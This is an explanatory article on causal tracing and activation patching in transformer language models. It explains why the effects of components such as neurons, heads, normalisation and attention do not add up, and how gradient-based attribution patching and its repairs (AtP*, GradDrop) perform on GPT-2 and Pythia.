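# Non-linearity and causal tracing in deep networks: why the effects of components do not add up

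## What would it mean for the effects of a network's parts to add up?

Causal tracing, or activation patching, is a family of methods for finding which internal parts of a neural network bring about a particular output. A researcher runs the network, overwrites the activity of one part, lets the rest of the computation continue, and records how much the output changes as that part's effect. Repeating this for every part gives a ranking, in which a few parts often have much larger effects than the rest.

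Such a ranking can be read as a division of credit if the effects add up, as they do in a linear function, where two parts with separate effects of 2 and 1 have a joint effect of 3. Neural networks are non-linear, so the effect of changing one part depends on the state of the others. The separate effects can add up to more or less than the joint effect, or to zero even when the joint effect is large. The evidence is mixed on how often this happens in practice and how large the discrepancy is. Most of it comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

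### The transformer as a running sum

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. It first looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every later step adds to the residual stream.

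Attention layers and MLP layers alternate. An attention layer consists of several attention heads in parallel, and heads are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. A head gives a weight to the current token and each earlier one, and it is said to "attend" to a token when that weight is large. It applies a linear transformation to the stream at each of these tokens' positions, then adds the weighted average of the results to the stream at its own position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector that it adds back to the stream. The outputs of the non-linear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of these experiments,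 has 12 layers of each kind and 12 heads per attention layer, or 144 heads in all. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales them to sum to one, which gives the probabilities.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, drew attention to how much of this is plain addition. At any position,

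final stream = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers.

The unembedding is linear too, so the sum carries over to the logits. For example, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is the dot product of the final residual stream with one fixed direction. Each head and each MLP layer therefore contributes a definite amount to this difference, and the amounts add up to the whole. This gives rise to the hope that credit can be divided among components by addition. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) rely on the same fact in *How to use and interpret activation patching* when they recommend logit differences as the natural unit for transformers.

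The identity holds only up to layer normalisation, which rescales the stream. Elhage and colleagues set this step aside in their study of toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. A more serious limit is that the identity describes only what each head wrote in one run on one prompt. It does not give how the output would have changed if one head had written something else, because every later head and MLP layer computes its output from a stream that contains the earlier outputs.

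### Measuring the effect of one component

A "component" is any internal part of a network whose effect one measures. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) uses the word mainly for neurons and attention heads. More broadly, it also covers whole MLP layers and learned features, which are patterns of activation that an auxiliary model identifies.

The metric is the single number used to measure a change in behaviour, and the choice of metric affects whether effects add up. Probabilities depend exponentially on logits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. The same component raises the logit difference by 2 in both cases, provided it doesn't change the other logit.

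A component's effect on a metric is the difference in that metric between two runs on the same prompt, one with the component at its natural value and one with it forced to another value. Overwriting a component to remove its contribution is called ablation. The three common kinds are zero ablation, which sets the output to zero; mean ablation, which sets it to its average over a reference set of prompts; and resample ablation, which sets it to its value on another prompt. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy and suggested that this is because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as a constant. Mean ablation keeps that constant. If a head always outputs some name, for example, the mean preserves that it is a name but not which one.

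Activation patching takes the replacement value from a second prompt that differs from the first in one chosen respect. Heimersheim and Nanda use the recall of a city as their example, and the procedure runs like this:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and note the logits of "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation, say the output of one MLP layer at one position, with the saved one. Everything downstream recomputes.
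4. Measure how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every component of interest.

*PatchLens* (2026) describes the core of this method as two prompts and three forward passes. The method controls for more than cruder ablations do, because both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is. A component that deals with English, or with landmarks in general, behaves much the same in both runs, so patching it changes little. A large effect suggests that the component responds to which landmark is named. The result holds for the chosen prompts and may not hold for others. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the prompt that shows the behaviour into one that does not, and the two directions can give different results for the same component.

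The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the part of a treatment's effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that doesn't. In Pearl's 2001 example, a drug has a side effect that leads patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used the method to study gender bias in language models, chiefly GPT-2, with neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. In their worked example, the prompt "The nurse said that" gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio is about 13.1. To see how much of the change passes through a given neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set that one neuron to the value it takes for "man", and measured the ratio again.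 Mediation analysts call the resulting change the indirect effect, and the procedure is essentially activation patching. Neural networks are unusually well suited to this method because anyone can rerun a network on the same prompt, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

The term "causal tracing" comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023). Meng and colleagues wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved the activations. They then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". They repeated the noisy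 run many times, restoring one saved activation each time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the residual stream at a single point, layer 15 at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the contributions of MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall the facts.

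### Additivity and interaction

Take two components, A and B, and a metric m. Write m(none) for its value in the intact model, m(A) for its value with A ablated, and m(A,B) for its value with both ablated. The effect of A is then m(none) − m(A), and the joint effect of the pair is m(none) − m(A,B). The effects are additive if

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B,

and the interaction is whatever is left over:

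interaction = joint effect − effect of A − effect of B.

Rearranging the terms shows that the interaction is also the amount by which A's effect changes once B is removed, which is often the more useful way to read it. The interaction is symmetrical, so B's effect changes by the same amount once A is removed.

Two small units show how the effects of inputs can fail to add up. Each has two inputs, a and b, which are 0 or 1, and each uses ReLU, a common non-linear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The AND unit computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The OR unit computes (a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 if at least one input is 1. Both units start with a = b = 1, where they output 1, and "removing" an input means setting it to 0. The plain sum a + b serves as a comparison.

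| Unit | Output at a = b = 1 | Effect of removing a | Effect of removing b | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

In the AND unit, each input gets credit for the entire output, so the credits add up to twice the output. In the OR unit, neither input gets any credit. Someone who removed inputs one at a time and discarded those that made no difference would discard both, and the output would fall to 0. The OR unit is the sum of the inputs minus the AND unit, so the same ReLU produces the double counting in AND and, with its sign reversed, the missing credit in OR.

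The joint effect of three components is the sum of their separate effects, an interaction for each of the three pairs, and a further term for the triple that the pairs don't account for. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that, in general, the effect of patching the activations of any set of components is the sum of their single effects plus one interaction for every subset of two or more.

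The formula does not determine how large the interactions are in a trained network. In an early measurement, Vig and colleagues compared the sum of the single effects with the effect of changing all the components at once. For attention heads in several sizes of GPT-2, the two were close, differing by 0.7% to 11.3% of the joint effect. For the neurons of GPT-2 small, however, the single effects summed to only 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3.

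Vig and colleagues interpret the second result as synergy among neurons, but part of it probably comes from the metric. A ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of a logit difference, so changes that add in logits multiply in the ratio. If ten neurons each raise the ratio by half, their separate effects of 0.5 sum to 5, but their joint effect is 1.5 to the tenth power minus 1, or about 57. For GPT-2 small, the logarithm of the joint result, ln(113.3), is about 4.7, not far from 4.0. This comparison is rough because the published figures are averages over many prompts. The test on attention heads used other prompts, on which even the full change of input moved the ratio by only 25% in GPT-2 small, and the exponential is nearly linear over so small a change. Whether effects add up therefore depends on the components, the metric and the prompts, and changing the metric alone can create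 or remove an interaction.

### From single scores to circuits and edits

Much of the later evidence concerns one task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The usual metric is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. GPT-2 small has an average difference of 3.56 and gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues attributed most of this performance to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Duplicate Token Heads, at the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction Heads send the same signal by another route, using Previous Token Heads, which copy information about a token to the position after it. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers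 the Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logits of the names they attend to, which works against the right answer. Backup Name Mover Heads do the copying if a researcher ablates the regular Name Mover Heads.

A circuit is a set of components, like this one, that is claimed to carry out a behaviour. Researchers check a circuit by ablating everything outside it and seeing whether the behaviour survives. Finding a circuit is harder because 144 heads have too many subsets to test, so researchers usually score components one at a time and use the scores to choose a set. Vig and colleagues did this in one of their two selection methods, taking the heads with the largest individual effects. Their other method added heads one by one, based on how much each contributed beyond those already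 chosen. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, nearly every study in the field now uses single-component scores to select or ablate sets.

In preliminary tests, Wang and colleagues ablated the MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time. The model still did the IOI task well unless the ablated layer was the first. When they ablated all eleven later MLP layers together, the model could no longer do the task. This result alone does not prove that the layers interact, because eleven small losses might add up to a large one. But it does show that a set of layers can be necessary for a task even when the model does well without any one of them.

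Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured an interaction on this task. They replaced the outputs of heads with their values on prompts containing three unrelated names, which have no right answer. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. If the two effects added up, ablating all 144 heads would lower it by 6.19. Ablating them all lowered it by only 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone, so the interaction is about −2.5. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is intact. Once the circuit is ablated, they shift the output towards the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by about 1.1. Scoring these heads in the intact model would therefore give the wrong sign for their effect in the damaged one.

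Model editing relies on single scores too. Meng and colleagues used their traces to choose a mid-network MLP layer, then rewrote a weight matrix in it so that, for instance, the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. This method, ROME, produced the new answer 99.8% of the time in a test on 10,000 records. Its successor, MEMIT, can edit up to 10,000 facts, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023), and spreads its changes over several MLP layers. The choice of layers rests on an additive picture, in which the middle MLP layers each add some information about the subject and attention copies the total to the end of the prompt. If the layers' contributions do add up, an editor can use scores taken one layer at a time to predict the effect of changing several. If the layers can stand in for one another, a low-scoring layer may still be able to supply the old fact, and an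 edit aimed at the high-scoring layers would leave that fact in place.

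## Where in a transformer does one component's effect come to depend on the others?

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer is linear. The matrix multiplications in heads, MLP layers and the unembedding turn a sum of inputs into the sum of their separate outputs, so they cannot create an interaction between two components. Interactions come from the activation function in an MLP neuron, the product in a gated MLP, the attention pattern, the normalisation of the residual stream and, after the last layer, the metric.

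All of these except the metric take their input from the residual stream. Suppose components A and B have written vectors a and b to the stream, and r is the rest of it. A later operation f receives r + a + b, and A's effect on its output, measured by removing a, is f(r + a + b) − f(r + b). If f is linear, r and b cancel and the difference depends on a alone. Otherwise they generally do not cancel, and A's effect depends on what B and the other components wrote.

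### Activation functions

A standard MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out · act(W_in x + b_in) + b_out,

where x is the normalised stream vector, the W's are learned matrices, the b's are learned constants, and act is the non-linear step, called the activation function. Just before the activation function, each neuron has a single number z, its pre-activation. While the normalisation scale stays the same, z is a plain sum with one contribution from each earlier component.

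The activation function may be ReLU or, as in GPT-2, the smoother GELU, which is z times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table shows what happens when a component adds 2 to z, for three totals from the other components.

| z without the component | z with it | Effect on a ReLU neuron | Effect on a GELU neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 0 | −0.15 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
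| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.15 |

The component writes the same vector in all three rows. Its effect on the ReLU neuron ranges from 0 to the full 2, because the other components determine how far z is from the threshold at zero. With GELU, even the sign of the effect changes, because the function dips slightly below zero for negative z.

A ReLU neuron is linear on either side of its threshold, so the effects of changes to its input z add exactly as long as no combination of the changes carries z across zero. GELU curves everywhere, but it is almost straight a few units away from zero. Effects therefore tend to add only when the changes are small. But each MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so even a modest change to the residual stream is likely to push some of them across zero.

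### Gated MLPs

Many recent models, including LLaMA 2 and Gemma, have a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two pre-activations and multiplies them after applying an activation function to one:

MLP(x) = W_out [act(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)],

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In the GeGLU version the activation function is GELU. In SwiGLU it is Swish, z / (1 + e^(−z)), which has a similar shape.

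Call the two factors of one neuron g and u, so that its output is gu. If removing A lowers g by a, and removing B lowers u by b, then

joint effect = au + bg − ab.

The first two terms are the separate effects of A and B, and −ab is the interaction. With g = 2, u = 3, a = 1 and b = 2, the separate effects are 3 and 4 and the interaction is −2, so the joint effect is 5. The effect of A is proportional to u, which A may not influence. If other components changed u from 3 to −3, removing A would raise the neuron's output by 3 instead of lowering it by 3.

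Unlike a ReLU neuron, a product has no region where the effects of changing both factors add exactly. The interaction is still small when both changes are small. Increasing either factor alone by 10% raises the output by 10%, and increasing both raises it by 21%, so the interaction is 1% of the original output.

### Attention

For a head at position i, which can attend to positions j up to and including i, the computation is

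score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum of exp(score(i, k)) over all k

output(i) = W_O × sum over j of weight(i, j) W_V x_j.

The vector W_Q x_i is the query, W_K x_j is a key, W_V x_j is a value, and d is the dimension of the query. The effects of components, including those at different positions, come to depend on one another at three points in this computation.

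An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so it behaves much like a gated neuron. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-Inhibition Heads change the queries of the Name Mover Heads. How much this lowers the attention to "John" depends on the key at "John", which in turn depends on what earlier components wrote there.

The softmax then makes each token's weight depend on every token's score, because the weights have to sum to one. If three tokens have equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.33. Raising one score by 2 increases that token's weight to 0.79 and lowers the other two weights to 0.11 each, although their scores haven't changed.

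Competition can also hide a component's importance. Suppose the three scores are 4, 4 and 0, the first two tokens both carry the name the head copies, and A and B are each responsible for one of the 4s. The combined weight on the name is then 0.991. Removing A's contribution changes the scores to 0, 4 and 0 but lowers this weight only to 0.982, because most of the weight moves to the other copy of the name. Removing B's contribution alone has the same effect. Removing both makes the scores equal and lowers the weight to 0.667. This drop of 0.324 is about 19 times the sum of the two separate drops. A gradient at the starting point would also be close to zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that gradient estimates of patching produce significant false negatives.

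Finally, the weights multiply the values. If a component has written 3 units in some direction at a token, a head passes on 0.3 units when it gives that token a weight of 0.1, and 2.7 units when the weight is 0.9. With the weights fixed, the head's output is linear in the values, which is why some tracing methods freeze the attention pattern.

These couplings seem to matter on real prompts. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda writes that the backup heads in GPT-2 small appear to shift their attention when a researcher ablates a Name Mover Head. He points to the softmax and the query-key product as the non-linear steps involved.

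### Normalisation

Every attention layer and every MLP layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, and so does the unembedding. GPT-2 small therefore has 25 normalisation steps. The two common versions are

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / σ,

where μ is the mean of the numbers in x, and γ and β are learned constants. In LayerNorm σ is the standard deviation of those numbers, and in RMSNorm it is their root mean square. As Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, explains, everything except the division by σ is linear, and one can fold it into the neighbouring weight matrices. Apart from a constant factor, σ is the length of the (centred) stream vector, so the non-linear part of normalisation is division by the stream's own length.

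Suppose one component adds 3 along one axis of the residual stream and another adds 4 along a second axis. The stream then has length 5, and dividing by that length normalises the contributions to 0.6 and 0.8. If the second component is removed, the length falls to 3 and the first contribution rises from 0.6 to 1, an increase of two thirds, even though the second component added nothing along the first axis.

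The coupling is weaker when the component's output is small compared with the stream. If the output is at right angles to the rest of the stream and a tenth as long, removing it shortens the stream by only 0.5%. According to Heimersheim, σ also varies little between inputs, except at the first token of a prompt and at the tokens that separate texts, where it tends to be much larger. But normalisation rescales everything in the stream, so it gives each component some influence over nearly every later one.

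### The metric

If the metric is a probability, the final softmax also makes each component's effect depend on the others. If only two answers are possible and their logits are equal, each has a probability of 0.50. If two components each add 2 to the right answer's logit, either one alone raises that answer's probability to 0.88, an increase of 0.38, so the separate effects sum to 0.76. Together, the two components raise the probability to 0.98, an increase of 0.48.

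Log-probabilities have a related problem. In one of Nanda's examples, the logit of "Rome" is 100 and every other logit is 0. If a patch lowers the logit of "Rome" to 0, the log-probability of "Paris" rises from −100 to about −10.8 in a vocabulary of GPT-2's size, although the patch did not change the logit of "Paris". The difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Berlin" stays at 0. This is the only non-linearity that a researcher can avoid by measuring something else.

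### How depth compounds the couplings

The operations inside the network recur in every layer, and later ones act on the results of earlier ones. For example, one gated neuron might output the product of what A and B wrote, and another the product of what C and D wrote. A gated neuron in the next layer can then multiply the two outputs. If all four contributions are 1, the final output is 1, and removing any of the four makes it 0. The separate effects therefore sum to 4, but removing all four together lowers the output by only 1. Adding the interactions of the six pairs brings the total to −2, and the interactions among three and four components must also be included to get the true joint effect of 1.

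One layer of products thus allows interactions between two components, two layers allow interactions between up to four, and the maximum doubles with each further layer. It grows faster with attention, because a head multiplies a query, a key and a value. The high-order terms can still be small. If each of the four contributions above falls by only 10%, the four-way term is 0.01% of the output. The residual stream also carries every component's output forward unchanged, alongside whatever later layers compute from it, so part of each component's effect on the final output is nearly additive.

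The earlier a component comes in the network, the more of the network can respond to it. An attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 23 more attention and MLP layers after it. Only the final normalisation follows a neuron in the last MLP layer, so such neurons are convenient for studying the effect of normalisation by itself.

### Reading contributions off the final sum

Direct logit attribution is a way of dividing a logit among components using a single run of the model. The researcher saves each component's output c and the scale σ of the final normalisation, then computes

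attribution of c = (c − mean of c) / σ · w,

where w is the unembedding direction for the token in question, with γ folded in. Because σ is the same for every component, the attributions add up to the logit, apart from constant terms and the share of the token embedding. The method is popular because it is cheap and its results are additive by construction.

Direct logit attribution approximates a component's direct effect, which is the change in the logit from removing the component's output from the final residual stream while holding every later head and MLP layer at its original output. The total effect also includes how those later components respond to the removal. Direct logit attribution leaves out that response by design, so a head that works mainly by changing what later heads do can score close to zero and still be necessary.

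It can miss part of the direct effect as well, because removing a component changes σ. If r is the final stream (centred, for simplicity) and σ′ is the scale after the removal, then

direct effect − attribution = (r − c) · w × (1/σ − 1/σ′).

In the example with 3 and 4, suppose the logit reads only the first axis. The component on the second axis gets an attribution of 0, but removing it raises the logit from 0.6 to 1, so its direct effect is −0.4.

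In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons that affect the output almost entirely through the final LayerNorm. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in it have almost no influence on the logits. Certain neurons in the last MLP layer, called entropy neurons, write large vectors into these directions. This makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and the logits move closer together. The model becomes less confident, but its ranking of the tokens hardly changes.

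To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average value over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in the model's loss, once with σ free to change and once with σ fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the effect with σ fixed was only a small fraction of the full effect. When a passage repeated itself, limiting one of these neurons to its average activation from the first occurrence reduced the entropy of the output, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, by up to 70%. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in other model families, including LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters.

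The discrepancy is more general for attention heads. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) computed the attribution and the direct effect of every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average error was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). This is compatible with the result for random neurons, because a head usually writes a larger vector than a neuron, and because Baroni and colleagues measured the logit of the correct token, whereas Stolfo and colleagues measured the loss. Part of the error in a single logit may be a shift that all logits share, which affects neither the loss nor a logit difference, so the 49% figure might not apply to studies that use logit differences.

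### Freezing the scale and removing LayerNorm

Direct logit attribution freezes only the final scale. Researchers who trace paths through several layers often freeze the scales of earlier normalisation steps too, which makes each step linear. If they use the values of σ from the run they are studying, the frozen model reproduces that run exactly, and errors appear only when they change something. Replacing σ with one average for all inputs is a cruder approximation. When Heimersheim did this to all the normalisation steps of GPT-2 small at once, the loss, normally about 3, stayed far above 20 or became undefined, and fine-tuning could not repair the model.

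He found that the model could adapt if he replaced the steps gradually and trained it a little after each replacement. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to its original training data.
2. Replace σ in the normalisation step before the first MLP layer with its current average, and train for a few more steps until the loss settles.
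3. Do the same for the other MLP layers, then for the steps that feed attention, and last for the one before the unembedding.

Throughout the process, they included a penalty in the loss to push σ towards the same value at all positions. As a control, they fine-tuned copies of the models for just as long with LayerNorm in place. The table gives the resulting losses on a filtered version of the Pile, a large public text collection.

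| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Original | Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned, without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 300 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 medium | 500 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 large | 600 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing LayerNorm raises the loss by between 0.03 and 0.10 compared with the original models. A rise of 0.10 means the model gives the right token about 10% less probability, in relative terms. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the control models. GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm also did so badly on a very small number of sequences in the unfiltered Pile that its average loss there rose to 130, although its median loss was close to the original's.

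The models without LayerNorm are overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy of the output fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss, as expected if those neurons work through the final normalisation. Heimersheim had taken his own success in removing LayerNorm as evidence that freezing the scale probably hides nothing important. The entropy neurons are at least one exception, and a researcher who froze the scale while studying where a model's confidence comes from would miss them.

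The 2025 paper concludes that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. The version for a 2026 conference, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models can perform comparably without it. The evidence supports only this narrower claim, since GPT-2 XL is small by current standards.

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small reduced the error of direct logit attribution from 49% to exactly 0%. The error was 58% in the control model, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the improvement. The error is zero because the two formulas are identical once σ is a constant. This result applies only to direct effects, because attention and the MLP layers are still non-linear.

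Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching from a gradient instead of rerunning the model for each component. Nanda called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for this method. Lengthening the residual stream vector without changing its direction leaves the normalised vector unchanged, so the gradient along that direction is zero. If a patch reverses the stream from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), the first normalised coordinate changes by −2, but the gradient predicts no change.

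Baroni and colleagues therefore expected attribution patching to become more accurate without LayerNorm, but they found no improvement. They compared it with activation patching on 480 IOI prompts, replacing the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 small, and measured the error in normalised logit differences, summed over positions. Without LayerNorm, the error per layer was on average 0.026 higher than in the control model, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers.

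In this setting, most of the error must therefore come from attention, the MLP activation functions, or both, and the experiment does not separate the two. The metric is not responsible, because once LayerNorm is gone, a logit difference is exactly linear in the final residual stream.

The comparison by Baroni and colleagues also does not rule out LayerNorm as a source of error in general. They patched the whole residual stream, where Nanda had found the gradient estimate least reliable. Such a large change alters many later queries, keys and neurons at once, and the errors from these may be much larger than the error from normalisation. The comparison does not cover the outputs of single heads, for which Nanda found the estimate good even with LayerNorm in place. The model without LayerNorm also has different weights, and fine-tuning may have moved some of the non-linear computation into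 attention or the MLP layers. Errors from different operations can also cancel, so removing one source may not reduce the total.

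## How far can a gradient predict the effect of changing a component?

Measuring every effect exactly takes one run of the network per component, which becomes impractical when there are many components. For a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations that could be patched in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. But a gradient gives the slope of the metric at one point, and a patch moves the activation some distance from that point. The estimate is therefore accurate only to the extent that the metric changes linearly with the activation over that distance.

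### The estimate and its cost

Treat the metric as a function M(a) of one component's activation a, with the prompt and the earlier parts of the network held fixed. By Taylor's theorem, a patch that changes a to a + δ changes the metric by

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · δ + terms of second and higher order in δ.

Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest. The gradient ∇M(a) lists the slope of the metric with respect to each number in a, so the estimate multiplies each number's change by its slope and adds up the products. The procedure is:

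1. Run the model on the prompt that supplies the replacement values and save its activations.
2. Run it on the prompt under study, save the activations again and compute the metric.
3. Backpropagate from the metric to get its gradient with respect to every activation in the second run.
4. For each component, take the dot product of the gradient with the difference between the two saved activations.

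A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four, however many components there are. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that the procedure reduces the compute by a factor of about 30,000.

The estimates for the heads of one layer always sum to the estimate for the layer, even when the true effects don't add, because a dot product is a sum. The estimates don't add up across layers, because the estimate for an early head includes any part of its effect that passes through later heads, and adding the later heads' estimates would count that part twice.

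### Small patches and large ones

Nanda compared gradient-based estimates with exact patches on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They agreed well for the outputs of single heads, for the heads' queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for the outputs of whole layers other than the first MLP layer. They agreed poorly for that layer and for the residual stream. He attributes most of the disagreement to the size of the patch relative to the stream. The first MLP layer may be a special case, since it seems to act as an extension of the token embedding in GPT-2 small. The model's token inputs come from a finite list, so there is little reason for it to behave linearly between one token's embedding and another's.

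Later measurements show the same pattern. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a median relative error of 5.1% for attention heads and 42.1% for the residual stream in GPT-2 small. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the error was 5.4% for heads and 45.6% for MLP layer outputs. The MLP result is worse than Nanda's result for whole layers.

Nanda recommends the gradient method for finding candidates, which a researcher then checks with exact patches. An overestimate leads to one unnecessary check, but the researcher will never check a component whose effect the method badly underestimates. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of these underestimates.

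### Saturation

If a head's other attention scores stay fixed, the weight on one token is a sigmoid of that token's score relative to the rest:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

At s = 6 the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0025. The table shows the change in weight that the slope predicts when the score changes by 8, from three starting points.

| Starting score | Change in score | Predicted change in weight | Actual change in weight |
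|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −8 | −0.02 | −0.88 |
| −2 | +8 | +0.84 | +0.88 |
| 0 | +8 | +2.00 | +0.50 |

In the first row, the head almost entirely stops attending to the token, and the gradient underestimates the change by about 98%. The second row reverses this change, and the gradient's estimate is nearly right. Noising and denoising can therefore give very different estimates even when their exact effects are equal and opposite. In the third row, the gradient predicts an attention weight above 1, which is impossible, but an exact check would reveal the error.

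Kramár and colleagues saw this failure in Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, on a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in. Many of the nodes that the gradient ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patch changed the attention weights a great deal. Their repair computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, the steps are:

1. Save the query from the second prompt, and the keys and attention weights from the clean run.
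2. Combine the new query with the clean keys and recompute the softmax.
3. Subtract the clean attention weights from the new ones.
4. Multiply each difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, and add up the products.

A key affects the attention weights at its own position and every later one, so its estimate is a sum over the queries at all those positions. The repair for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes. In the first row of the table, the repair would use the true change of −0.88. Any curvature after the softmax still causes an error.

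### Cancellation

The second failure can happen even when the gradient is nearly right everywhere. Suppose a component's direct effect on the output is +1.00 and its indirect effect, through later components, is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by only 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

The repair, GradDrop, breaks up the cancellation by blocking one layer at a time:

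1. Choose a layer and set the gradient through its contribution to the residual stream to zero.
2. Backpropagate and compute the estimate for every component.
3. Repeat for each of the L layers.
4. Average the absolute values of the L estimates and multiply by L / (L − 1), because blocking a component's own layer always gives zero.

Suppose the network in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves it at 0.01. The final score is 0.10. It equals the true total only by coincidence, but the component no longer drops out of the ranking. The score has no sign, so it can't serve as a share of the output.

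Kramár and colleagues tested whether cancellation was the cause by dividing the direct effect by the total effect for the three worst misses among Pythia-12B's neurons. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios are consistent with cancellation. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between different indirect routes.

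### What the repairs achieve on Pythia-12B

AtP* is attribution patching with both repairs. Kramár and colleagues tested it by counting the forward passes needed to find and verify the components with the largest effects. They compared it with patching components in random order, patching random subsets, and patching fixed blocks and then searching within those that had large effects. Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than any of these, and AtP* needed fewer still. For attention, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax, while GradDrop corrected the worst misses among neurons. Finding 90% of the top components was much easier than finding all of them, so the remaining misses were a small minority.

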